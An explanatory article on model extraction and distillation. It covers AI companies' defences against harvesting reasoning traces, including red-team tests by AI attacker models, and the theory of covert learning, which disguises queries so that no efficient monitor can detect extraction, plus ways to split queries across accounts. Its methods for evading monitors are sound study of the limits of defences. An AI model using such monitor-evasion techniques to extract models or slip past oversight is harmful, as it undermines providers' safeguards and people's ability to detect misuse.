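Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The proof-of-work defence by Dziedzic and colleagues also penalised suspicious clients, but it did so by requiring more computing time, and it still answered their queries.

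Both companies ban accounts in groups. OpenAI bans several thousand to tens of thousands a week, a rate that rose sharply in the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. OpenAI also changed its usage policy on 20 November. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to prepare training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, and businesses need prior approval to resell direct access.

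These measures cause problems for honest customers. Programs often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and OpenAI's system may then discard later reasoning. When it does, the model has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations without this loss. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to change their software and that it charges honest customers for requests its classifier blocks by mistake.

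Another objection is that hiding reasoning makes oversight harder. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model works on its own for a long time. Reasoning does not always reliably show what a model is doing, but it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A customer who sees only a summary may notice too late to prevent damage.

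Anthropic says its defences have also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider that does not block distillers keeps them as customers, at least until their copies compete with its models.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic reported "early evidence" that, by its own estimate, its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which was 10 to 100 times lower.

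A 90% fall would leave distillers with ten times as many reasoning tokens as a 99% fall. If they had been extracting a billion a week, they would be left with 100 million after a 90% fall and 10 million after a 99% fall. Ten million might be too few for a large training run, while 100 million could still be useful.

The figure covers only hidden reasoning, so the collection of ordinary answers or summaries may not have fallen as much. In Anthropic's own experiment, the student model trained on summaries scored only 8.6 points below the one trained on full traces. A distiller who lost access to all hidden traces could still train on summaries.

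日本時事新聞 also describes the figure as covering extraction on Anthropic's own platform. The networks that Anthropic described in February also used third-party cloud platforms, so some of the extraction may have moved there. A company can count only the extraction it recognises, so an attack that the classifiers missed would lower the measured amount of harvested data just as a blocked attack would.

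The false positive rate of under 0.1% means that the classifiers block fewer than one honest request in a thousand, whereas the filter by Atli and colleagues rejected 7% of honest bird photographs. But chatbots receive so many requests that even a low rate can affect many people. If one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt, and the classifiers caught every attempt while blocking 0.1% of honest requests, about half of all blocked requests would be honest.

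*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared the robustness of the system with that of its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The comparison may be encouraging, but those safeguards are also heuristic. Anthropic also warned that distillers could move to less protected models, and urged other developers, platforms and resellers to adopt similar defences.

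### What OpenAI's 0.2 percent measures

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see and could change their approach after each response. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning from an earlier question fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

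These attackers are a harder test than the fixed attacks used against PRADA because they react to the defence. The 16,000 prompts of 24 and 25 July would yield about 8,600 traces at a success rate of 54%, and 32 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, an attacker would need 270 times as many attempts to collect the same number of traces, and each attempt risks a ban.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new defences, because the models also differ. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The six attackers may also have missed methods that a company would find during months of work. A company that found a working method could use it from thousands of accounts, and the average would then be a poor guide to its success rate. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for honest requests blocked by mistake, so nobody can compare the effect on its customers with the effect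 on Anthropic's.

### How much rival models owe to distillation

The American companies have an interest in how the public answers this question. Anthropic argues that progress at the accused companies depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that people wrongly treat this progress as evidence that export controls on advanced chips have failed. OpenAI used its November report to support stricter chip controls and a law that would let the US government identify and punish foreign groups that extract capabilities. AI CERTs reports that critics suspect Anthropic of seeking political influence and point out that Anthropic itself faces lawsuits over copying data.

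The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, treats the size of the performance benefit as the core question. It also notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini, so the accused companies were not the only ones to learn from another company's model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. But the effort a company puts into collecting data shows how much it hopes to gain, and the actual gain may be smaller. DeepSeek, which features most prominently in the American accusations, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

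The total volume in February was also modest compared with the many trillions of tokens on which developers train large language models. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion. Anthropic's October statement suggests much larger campaigns, since the company refused traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. However, proxy services mix distillation with other customers' requests, and much of that traffic may have been input rather than answers.

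Volume is an imperfect measure. Developers first use most of the training text to teach a model general language and knowledge, then use a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples to teach it skills such as reasoning and coding. Answers from a stronger model could make a large difference at that later stage. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A short grade can guide reinforcement learning without adding much text.

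The student models trained by Anthropic and OpenAI show that training on full traces can raise scores by several points more than training on summaries. Measuring how much a Chinese model gained from distillation would require training it twice, with and without the distilled data. Only the accused companies have the data and training methods to do this. The Frontier Model Forum's point about computing power also applies to these companies, which could not have turned the answers into a competitive model without enough chips.

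## A proof of what query monitoring cannot do

Chatbot providers traced distillation campaigns partly by using information other than the queries. PRADA and the other academic detectors used only the queries, and attackers evaded them. Those failures don't show whether a better detector of the same kind could succeed. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer states a theorem that rules this out for models computable by small decision trees, assuming that Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard.

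In this proof, the attacker uses cryptography to disguise useful queries as random ones, and any efficient monitor that could tell the two apart would also solve LPN. The disguise comes from Canetti and Karchmer's Covert Learning paper. It works for noisy parities, but the paper's algorithm for decision trees contains an error, so the theorem is better supported for parities than for trees.

### Why noise makes a parity hard to learn

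The noisy parity from the first section has a secret n-bit string, k. It adds the input bits that k selects, and it errs with probability p. All additions below are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and adding two strings means adding them bit by bit.

Without errors, slightly more than n random examples would be enough to find k. Each example is a linear equation in the bits of k, and elimination, the method taught in school, solves the system by adding equations together. With errors, every addition brings in another label that may be wrong. A sum of m labels is correct with probability

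½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵐ

For p = 0.1, a sum of ten labels is correct 55% of the time. A sum of 50 is correct 50.0007% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The chosen-query attack in the first section avoids this problem because it adds only two labels at a time.

An algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman uses fewer additions, but it needs about as many random examples as steps. With only polynomially many examples, the running time rises from about 2^(n/log n) to about 2^(n/log log n). Vaikuntanathan and colleagues still listed the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm as the fastest in April 2026.

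Cryptographers often use a second form of LPN, which assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell the labels of a noisy parity from coin flips, even when it sees the inputs. The two forms are equivalent, because an efficient algorithm for either one gives an efficient algorithm for the other. The disguise depends on a variant in which the secret contains few 1s, and the problem stays hard in this variant as long as the 1s are as frequent as the errors.

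### What the observer may learn

Canetti and Karchmer introduce their problem through the example of a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein. She chooses the experiments and wants to be the only one who learns anything from them, but everyone in the laboratory can see them and their results. Model extraction has the same structure, with the attacker in Alice's role and the provider's monitor in the role of her colleagues.

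Ordinary learning algorithms reveal everything they learn to anyone watching them. An observer of the binary search on the circle, for example, finds the line at the same moment as the attacker. Canetti and Karchmer knew of no earlier learning algorithm that chooses its queries and avoids this.

The definition has two requirements. The learner must, with high probability, produce a model whose loss is close to the best achievable within a family of models the learner has picked. An efficient observer must also learn nothing from the full transcript of queries and answers beyond what it could learn from random examples.

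A simulator makes the second demand precise. It is an efficient program that writes a fake transcript using only random labelled examples and the number of queries. It cannot query the victim and is not given the family the learner picked. The learning algorithm is covert if no efficient observer can tell fake transcripts from real ones, even an observer who picked the victim and the family. If it is covert, the real transcript lets such an observer work out only what it could have worked out from random examples.

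The simulator needs those examples because the observer sees true answers however the learner disguises its queries. The definition is therefore interesting only where random examples are not enough to learn the function efficiently, since otherwise the learner can send random queries.

The family of models is itself worth hiding. For example, a drug company's choice of features to test may reveal expertise that a competitor would want.

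### Masking a query

Take a victim with the four-bit secret k = 1010, which adds the first and third bits of its input. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it makes no errors. The attacker starts with four random queries:

| Query | First bit + third bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1100 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0110 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1011 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 0001 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The attacker wants the answer to q = 1000, because it equals the first bit of the secret. Sending q openly would reveal the plan, so the attacker masks it:

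1. Secretly choose some of the random queries, here x₁ and x₄, and add them: 1100 + 0001 = 1101.
2. Add a noise string e with few 1s, here 0001, which gives 1100.
3. Add q, which gives 0100, and send that to the victim. The answer is 0.
4. Add the answers to the chosen random queries, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₄. The result is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is the first bit of k.

Unmasking works because a parity is linear, so its answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of its answers to each input. The noise string did not affect the result here because it flipped the fourth bit, which k ignores. With e = 0010, it would have flipped the third bit, making the masked query 0111 and its answer 1. The unmasked result would then have been 1 + 1 + 0 = 0, which is wrong.

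In the general version, the attacker sends n random queries and uses a string s to record which of them it chose. Each bit of s, e and k is 1 with probability 1/√n, and the victim errs at the same rate. With n = 100, each string has about ten 1s and the error rate is 10%. The unmasked answer can be wrong because e flipped bits that k uses, because some labels used for unmasking were wrong, or because the victim answered the masked query wrongly. For a typical 100-bit secret, the unmasked answer is correct about 50.6% of the time. Canetti and Karchmer prove that this rate exceeds 50.1% for large n. The attacker repeats the process many times with fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

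Both s and e are needed, and both must be sparse. If s chose half the random queries, unmasking would use about 50 labels, and their errors would obscure the answer. Without e, the observer could subtract each of the 100 possible wanted queries in turn and solve for s by elimination. The right guess would give an s with about ten 1s, while a wrong one would typically give about 50.

With the noise added, the observer faces an LPN problem in which the random queries are the examples and s is the secret. Each bit of the mask is the parity of the corresponding bits of the random queries selected by the 1s in s, with an occasional error. If LPN is hard, the masks look random, and so do the masked queries. The answers also look random because the victim is a noisy parity. The simulator here needs no examples and generates random queries, each paired with a coin flip as its answer.

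With small changes, the same procedure lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. Canetti and Karchmer turn it into a public-key encryption scheme for messages of nearly √n bits. The masking that protects the attacker therefore has a proof of security.

### The step to decision trees

A decision tree can be described by a sum of parities, even though it is not linear. If we write the labels and the output of each parity as +1 and −1, any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. The weight of each parity is the average, over all inputs, of the product of its output and the function's.

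A weighted sum of a few parities, each over few features, closely approximates a small tree. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ. In a tree with 100 leaves, the leaves deeper than ten tests together receive less than 10% of the inputs, so cutting the tree off at that depth changes few of its outputs. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm uses chosen queries to find every parity with a noticeable weight. The learner then estimates the weights from random examples and uses the sign of the weighted sum as a surrogate for the tree.

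Canetti and Karchmer mask the Goldreich-Levin queries as they did for parities. They state that the surrogate's error is at most four times that of the best small tree, plus ε. If the victim is a small tree, the bound is ε. The result requires a stronger assumption, subexponential LPN, which says roughly that even an algorithm running for 2^√n steps cannot solve LPN. For n = 10,000 that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm takes about 2⁷⁵⁰, so the assumption leaves a wide margin.

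Unmasking is difficult because a tree's answers to x₁ and x₄ do not determine its answer to x₁ + x₄, so the learner cannot remove the mask by adding labels. The algorithm in the paper's September 2021 version instead draws a fresh random string r and looks at its bits at the positions where s has a 1. It keeps the victim's answer if those bits contain an even number of 1s and reverses it if the number is odd. An even number is slightly more likely, with probability at least ½ + 1/(3n²), according to a lemma.

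That lemma is false for the strings the algorithm uses. The algorithm discards any s with too few 1s, and if s contains at least one 1 and r is uniformly random, odd and even are exactly equally likely. The algorithm therefore reverses each answer with probability 1/2, which destroys all the information in it. The lemma's proof mistakenly starts from a small advantage that exists only because s is sometimes all zeros, then subtracts a larger quantity, a bound on the probability of discarding s.

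The attack on noisy parities does not use this lemma, so it is unaffected. A covert learner for decision trees may still exist, but it would need a different way to unmask the answers.

### Completeness and soundness

Karchmer gives an abstract definition of observational defences, which covers PRADA and the monitors for decision trees, and defines two properties they can have:

- **Completeness:** honest clients can use the model freely.
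- **Soundness:** the defence catches clients who are extracting the model and prevents them from copying it.

A provider can easily have one without the other. A service that answers everyone is complete, and one that answers nobody is sound.

Karchmer first gives an argument in the provider's favour. Suppose that honest clients send random inputs of the kind the model is meant for, and that the defence stops anyone who behaves noticeably differently. An attacker who wants to keep receiving answers must then behave like an honest client, and can learn only what a client could learn from random examples. If learning the model from random examples is hard on average, the attacker fails. The defence would then be provably secure against extraction under that hardness assumption. Karchmer presents this reasoning as implicit in earlier detectors.

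Even if such a defence existed, the hardness assumption would often be false for the models companies sell. The owner usually trained the victim on labelled examples. If those were enough for the owner, a similar number of answers to ordinary queries should normally be enough for an attacker with similar computing power. The assumption is plausible only if the owner had some other advantage, such as rules written by experts or the ability to choose its own experiments.

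### Why the monitor must miss the attack

The main theorem concerns an important case, models computable by polynomial-size decision trees. If subexponential LPN is hard, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound if it has even a basic form of completeness.

The proof idea is to use the monitor itself as a code-breaking machine. Suppose a monitor blocks 1% of honest clients who send random queries, and 50% of attackers who send masked ones. Someone who wants to know whether a list of strings is masked or random can then proceed as follows:

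1. Take a model of the right kind and calculate its answers to all the strings on the list.
2. Show the strings and answers to the monitor.
3. Guess "masked" if the monitor blocks the client, and "random" otherwise.

This guess is "masked" for 50% of the masked lists but only 1% of the random ones. Repeating the test on fresh lists would distinguish masked strings from random ones as reliably as desired, which contradicts the LPN assumption. The monitor must therefore block attackers and honest clients at rates that differ only negligibly, so if it blocks 1% of honest clients, it also blocks about 1% of attackers.

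Knowing the model does not help the provider detect the attack. The attacker can write all the masked queries before seeing any answers, so the queries contain no information about the model. The attacker also needs no knowledge of the monitor. The adaptive attacks on ModelGuard and antidistillation sampling each exploited the details of one defence, whereas a covert attack would pass every efficient monitor, existing or future, that serves clients who send random queries.

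The argument is complete for noisy parities, but for decision trees it needs a covert learner, and the one Canetti and Karchmer describe does not work as written. The theorem for trees is best treated as plausible but unproven until someone supplies an algorithm without that error.

A faster algorithm for LPN would help the provider here, because it would let a monitor recognise the masks.

### Random strings and real customers

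In the theorem, honest clients send uniformly random bits. If a model takes yes-or-no answers to a hundred questions, random bits could be a real input, though few customers would answer at random. For an image classifier, random bits look like static. A simple filter would reject them without inconveniencing anyone, and the theorem does not apply to such a filter because it does not serve clients who send random bits.

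Masked queries would have to look like photographs to get past a filter of this kind. Nobody has built such a mask, but attackers may not need one. An attack like MixMatch uses images from the right domain, so its queries really are ordinary and a monitor is useless against it, even without the theorem. Covert learning matters for the remaining cases, where attackers can't learn enough from ordinary queries.

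Karchmer extends the attack from uniform inputs to product distributions that have a short description. In a product distribution, each feature is independent of the others but may have its own frequency. The extension applies to models that depend on only a logarithmic number of features, such as seven out of 100, and not to all small trees. Real features are rarely independent. In a credit application, for example, age, income and home ownership are correlated.

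*Learning with Distributional Inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique by generalising a method from 1991. Suppose a feature is 1 for a quarter of customers. The attacker can generate it from two uniformly random bits by setting it to 1 only when both bits are 1. Combining this conversion with the victim model gives a function of uniform bits, which the attacker can learn with an algorithm for uniform inputs. To predict the label of a real customer, the attacker runs the conversion backwards. A 1 must have come from 11, and for a 0 the attacker picks at random among 00, 01 and 10. In the covert version, the conversion turns masked strings that look uniform into queries that look like customers.

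The theorem also covers a narrow class of models. Because a neural network can compute a decision tree, a sound version of the theorem would also rule out a monitor guaranteed to protect every neural network. But it would not show that a provider cannot protect a particular network, and the theorem does not cover language models, whose inputs and outputs are text.

### How large the disguise has to be

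LPN is hard for large n. A cryptographer designing an encryption scheme can choose n, but an attacker has to accept the victim's number of features. With 100 features, the noise string has ten 1s on average and is empty for about one masked query in 38,000. For such a query, the monitor can solve for s by elimination after trying the 100 possible wanted queries, and it will notice that s is suspiciously sparse. With 10,000 features, the noise string is almost never empty.

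The number of queries is a second obstacle. At 50.6% accuracy per vote, recovering a 100-bit secret as reliably as the open attack does takes about 100,000 repetitions. Each repetition uses 100 random queries and 100 masked ones, so the total is about 20 million queries, compared with about 5,000 for the open attack. Hundreds of the masked queries would also reach the monitor without any noise.

For trees, the published algorithm would need far too many queries to be practical, even if it worked. With 100 features, 100 leaves and a permitted error of 10%, the formula for the number of queries gives roughly 10²¹, leaving out constant factors. Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-risk tree with 1,150 queries, without trying to hide the attack. Proofs in this field often use generous bounds, so a well-tuned program might need far fewer than 10²¹ queries, but the reduction would have to be enormous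 to make a practical difference to a provider.

The theorem is therefore evidence about what providers can hope to prove, but much weaker evidence about what attackers can do to a service today. No detector can be guaranteed sound for every model in the class, but a provider could still have one that stops every attack anyone has the resources to run.

### Caps, false answers and identity checks

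The theorem does not cover a cap on queries, because a cap applies to honest and malicious clients alike. A limit of 100,000 queries per account would stop the 20-million-query attack from a single account without having to detect it. It would also cut off honest clients who needed more queries, so the defence would not be complete for them.

The proof also partly covers defences that alter answers. Covert learners use only labels, so defences that distort the scores but keep the top label have no effect on them. A provider that falsifies labels for suspected attackers has to identify them from their queries, so the argument about blocking applies again. A monitor that falsified labels for attackers noticeably more often than for clients with random queries could be used to break LPN.

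The provider can still add random errors to everyone's answers, and covert attacks are unusually sensitive to this because they add up many labels. Suppose the provider of the 100-bit parity reverses another 10% of its answers at random, which raises the error rate from 10% to 18%. The covert attack then needs about 40 times as many queries as before, and the open attack about two and a half times as many. Honest customers also get nearly twice as many wrong answers.

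Canetti and Karchmer also studied observers who tamper with the answers. In what they call Covert Verifiable Learning, the learner starts with some labelled examples known to be correct. In each round it randomly chooses whether to learn or to test, and in a test it sends inputs whose labels it already knows. The observer cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot falsify answers in the learning rounds and reliably give correct ones in the tests. The learner can therefore detect the tampering and abandon the attempt, but it does not recover the true answers, so a provider willing to falsify labels for all its customers can still stop the attack.

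Identity checks, such as matching payment methods or IP addresses, use information that the abstract monitor lacks and that masking does not disguise.

### Attackers who divide their queries

Covert learning has produced few new algorithms since 2021. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro, Karchmer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the demanding definition and the need for hardness assumptions may explain the slow progress. The paper's main idea is that a learner with a private source of information can hide the result even from an observer with unlimited computing power. Most of its results concern quantum data, but it illustrates this idea with an ordinary parity.

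In their example, the observer sees the learner collect 90 independent, error-free examples of a 100-bit parity, which leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible secrets. The learner tests these candidates one by one using a private source that is too weak to reveal the secret on its own, while the observer can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

Canetti and Karchmer had already given such a method for functions that depend on few features. Their learner holds random labelled examples that the observer has never seen. It takes one, flips a bit and queries the new label. If the label changes, the function depends on that feature. A random string with one bit flipped is still a random string, so the queries look perfectly random to anyone without the original examples, and no assumption about LPN is needed.

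An attacker could get the same effect with two accounts, sending the random inputs from one and the flipped versions from the other. If the victim uses five of 100 features, flipping a relevant feature changes the label for at least one in 16 random inputs, so the chance of missing a given relevant feature after 200 pairs is at most about 0.0000025. Testing all 100 features this way takes 20,000 queries from each account. Once the attacker knows the five features, they can read the label for each of the 32 combinations from the random examples already collected.

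Even with unlimited computing power, a monitor that examines each account separately cannot tell either one from an honest client sending random queries. A monitor that pools the two accounts' queries will find thousands of pairs that differ in exactly one bit, which almost never happens by chance.

*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) generalised this to queries divided among k servers, any k − 1 of which may collude. For any fixed k, it gives an efficient learning algorithm for functions that are sums of few parities, which include shallow decision trees. If the servers are replaced by accounts, a provider that links all but one of an attacker's accounts still learns no more than it would from random examples. For this kind of model, the impossibility does not depend on the faulty lemma, but it holds only if the provider fails to link all k accounts.

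## What a formal guarantee would state and what it would change

Karchmer's result limits what a provider can prove about monitoring queries, but it might still be possible to prove that some other defence works. The MIT definition from the first section covers only the attacker's success, so a proof of protection needs a fuller definition.

### What a definition has to fix

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment. The attacker knows the class of models, such as all halfspaces in 64 dimensions, but not which member the service uses. After at most q queries, the attacker outputs a copy. The attack succeeds with confidence γ if, whichever model the service uses, the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least γ.

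A guarantee for the owner requires more than proving that an attack fails on some model in the class, because that model may not be the owner's. No one can prove that all attackers fail against one fixed model, because one possible attacker is a program that already contains the model and prints it without sending a query. Cryptographers avoid this problem by choosing the secret key at random. A definition of extraction could similarly draw the victim at random from the models that the attacker considers possible.

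For example, the owner of a bird classifier might want a proof that nobody with 10,000 unlabelled bird photographs, 100,000 queries and a year of computing time can build a copy more than 60% accurate, except with a probability of one in a million. In return, the defence would give honest customers at most one extra wrong label in a hundred.

Without that last condition, a service that returned random labels would qualify.

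The attacker's goal must be defined carefully because the attacker and the model's owner may measure success differently. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) give the example of an attacker who wants a language model's ability at one task, while the owner measures the copy over all possible inputs. A copy that does poorly on the owner's measure may still be good enough for the attacker.

The attacker's prior knowledge may matter most to an attack's success. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that access to data from the victim's domain affected success more than the method of choosing queries. It estimated that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the domain of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a 0.01% chance for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At those rates, an attacker using random inputs would send about ten million queries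 for each relevant image, or 10,000 for each relevant pair of sentences. An attacker who already has relevant images needs only one query for each.

The definition should also account for the attacker's prior knowledge by comparing the copy with the best model that the same attacker could build without any queries. Someone with 10,000 labelled bird photographs can train a reasonable classifier without using the service, and no defence can prevent that.

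### Models that nobody can extract

Some models satisfy a very strong definition. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with its secret key, but an efficient observer without the key cannot distinguish its outputs from coin flips, even if the observer chooses the inputs. Cryptographers construct such functions from standard hardness assumptions.

By definition, nobody can extract a pseudorandom function. Suppose an attacker built a copy that correctly predicted 51% of the function's outputs for new inputs. Predictions of real coin flips are right only 50% of the time, so by testing the copy on 100,000 new inputs, the attacker could almost certainly tell the function from coin flips, which contradicts the definition.

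Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with few layers can compute a pseudorandom function. ReLU can imitate logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(a + b − 1, 0) computes AND, since it is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a computes NOT. These two gates are enough to build any logic circuit. An attacker could also send numbers between 0 and 1, which might expose the network's inner workings, but a careful design prevents this.

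This does not protect useful models. A learner with random examples has less power than one who chooses the queries, so nobody could have trained the pseudorandom network from examples either. Its owner has it only because they picked the key and built the network around it. A bird classifier, by contrast, is produced by a training algorithm, so hardness can normally give its owner at most a proof that copying takes about as many queries as training took examples.

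An owner could try to combine the two by using the real model for ordinary inputs and a misleading function everywhere else. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is the line y = αx, where only values of x between 20 and 80 matter to customers. If the same line continues outside that range, two queries anywhere reveal α. If the owner adds one false line on each side, an attacker who doesn't know the range has to find five numbers and needs at least six queries. Two more false lines on each side raise this to nine numbers and at least ten queries.

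If the misleading part were pseudorandom, with a key unrelated to the real model, querying it would provably reveal nothing useful. But an attacker with photographs from the right domain would never need to query it. The owner would also need a reliable way to recognise ordinary inputs, and the filter by Atli and colleagues could not do this for everyday objects.

### Why every active learner is an attack

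In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples it wants labelled, usually to reduce the cost of human labelling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any such algorithm that can make up its own inputs can be used as an extraction attack. The attacker runs the algorithm and sends its queries to the service, which returns the labels. If the algorithm reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, so does the attack.

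Decades of results about efficient learning therefore describe successful attacks. For example, Kushilevitz and Mansour published an algorithm that learns decision trees with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε. A provider that returns exact labels from a small tree cannot guarantee security against attackers who can make that many queries. Conversely, an extraction attack is itself a learning algorithm, so if nobody can learn a class of models from chosen queries, nobody can extract its members.

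Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the link to test whether random errors would help. Suppose the service flips each label with probability ρ, below one half, and makes a fresh random choice every time. The attacker can repeat each query and take a majority vote. If the original attack needs q queries, they prove that the new one succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ after

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

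queries. Without errors, they extracted a halfspace with 64 features to within 0.0001 using 900 queries, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's price. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about two million queries, or $205. A better algorithm, which tolerates errors without repeating every question, needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Honest customers of that service would get the wrong label 40% of the time.

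Errors that depend on the input are harder to average out. In a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the service answers each query with a halfspace drawn at random from a family of accurate ones. The best active learning algorithms failed to recover the victim model, but a simpler algorithm that doesn't adapt its queries succeeded. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that owners might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

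### Plotting usefulness against leakage

Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, proposed a way to measure that sacrifice. The server's utility is how closely the answers it returns match those of the true model. The attacker's utility is how closely the attacker's copy matches the true model. Both range from 0 to 1. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives one point on a graph, with the server's utility on the horizontal axis. They call a set of these points an adversary-benignity curve. Below the 45-degree line, customers get more accurate answers than the attacker's copy gives.

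In one example, the victim model has a flat decision boundary in three dimensions, and the defence distorts its scores with a sine wave. With one setting of the defence, the service's labels matched the true model 86% of the time and the copy's labels matched it 92% of the time, so the copy was more accurate than the service. In a second test, the figures were 98% for the service and 90% for the copy, but the attacker's queries fell mostly on one side of the boundary, so better-chosen queries might have produced a more accurate copy. A guarantee would have to state the highest utility that any permitted attacker could reach.

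Xian and colleagues prove a result for one defence, in which the owner picks a region S containing a fraction 2ε of all inputs and answers queries there by flipping a coin. They assume that the owner can find a second model that disagrees with the victim model everywhere in S and agrees with it everywhere else.

If ε = 0.05, S contains 10% of inputs and 5% of the labels customers get are wrong. The victim and the second model each differ from the service's answers on 5% of inputs, so an attacker who looks for the model that best matches those answers cannot tell which is the victim. If the attacker guesses, the copy is either perfect or wrong on 10% of inputs, so on average it is wrong on 5%. Customers and the attacker both have a utility of 95%, so the defence harms them equally.

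This theorem concerns the accuracy of the copy, unlike the theorems for ModelGuard and QUEEN. But it covers only attackers who minimise contradictions and know nothing except the service's answers. If the attacker knows the true label of a single input in S, only one of the two candidates fits, and the copy is perfect.

In another test, Xian and colleagues used an algorithm to optimise the attacker's queries to a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 8s. Almost all the resulting points lay above the 45-degree line.

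### Model Privacy

Jie Ding also worked on the paper by Wang, Yang and Ding, which sets out a broader framework called Model Privacy. A defence's utility loss is the average error it adds to the answers that honest customers receive. Its privacy level after n queries is

PLₙ = min over attacks [ max over models ( expected error of the copy ) ]

The maximum scores each attack on the model in the class that the attack copies worst, and the minimum selects the attack with the best score. The framework compares only defences with the same utility loss and ranks the one with the higher privacy level as better.

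One of its theorems concerns linear classifiers that return only labels. The attacker draws queries at random from the same distribution as honest queries and may process the answers in any way. The rates in the table omit constant factors.

| Defence | Share of wrong labels for customers | Error of the best copy after n queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | shrinks like 1/n |
| Flip labels at random | U, below ½ | shrinks like 1/n |
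| Shift the boundary | U | stays proportional to U |

Flipping labels at random does not change the rate, but the constants that the rate omits can still matter. In the halfspace experiment, flipping 40% of the labels multiplied the number of queries by 40.

Shifting the decision boundary prevents the copy's error relative to the hidden original model from shrinking to zero, because the attacker learns the shifted boundary. But customers also receive answers from the shifted boundary, so with enough queries the attacker still gets an accurate copy of the service they pay for.

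Taking the maximum over models is another weakness for the owner. A high privacy level means that every attack does badly on at least one model in the class, but the owner's model may be easier to extract.

Wang, Yang and Ding can do better when they know the attacker's algorithm. If the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree by a standard statistical criterion, their defence, Order Disguise, adds errors that imitate a polynomial of a higher degree. The attacker then fits a needlessly complicated curve that predicts badly. They prove that the copy's error can become arbitrarily large compared with the error added for customers. However, the service has to see all the queries before it answers any, and the defence would not fool an attacker who already knew the right degree. They say that finding the best defence against attackers who send queries one at a time is an open problem.

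Misleading Shift, a proposed defence for classifiers, raises the score of whichever class is most common among the queries. In a test on a detector of toxic comments, the copies gave most comments the same label. The attackers in that test trained on the altered scores without correcting them. An attacker who knew the correct labels of a few comments might notice the shift and subtract it.

### Protocols that reveal only the answers

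Cryptographers have full proofs for a related problem, secure inference, in which a client uses a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the input. For example, a parent could have the model check baby monitor video without sharing the video with the company.

The usual proof for secure inference uses a simulator, as in covert learning, to show that the client could have produced everything it sees from its own input and the answer. The proof doesn't restrict what the answers reveal, because the client is supposed to receive them. A client who sends a million inputs still gets a million answers to train a surrogate on. Secure inference therefore guarantees, at best, that a client learns no more than it would from ordinary query access.

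Even this can make a large difference, as *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed. Most fast protocols at the time assumed that clients were semi-honest, following the protocol but possibly studying everything they received, whereas a real client can run altered software. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues presented the system at the August 2021 workshop where Vaikuntanathan spoke, according to the PPML programme.

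These protocols split each intermediate value into two shares, one for the client and one for the server. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is −3, the client might hold −10 and the server 7. Neither can work out the sum from its own share. They then jointly compute the ReLU, which should turn −3 into 0.

A malicious client can stop ReLU from changing −3 to 0. It adds 100 to its share, so the sum becomes 97, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its share of the result to restore −3. The server cannot detect the change because it has no access to the client's share.

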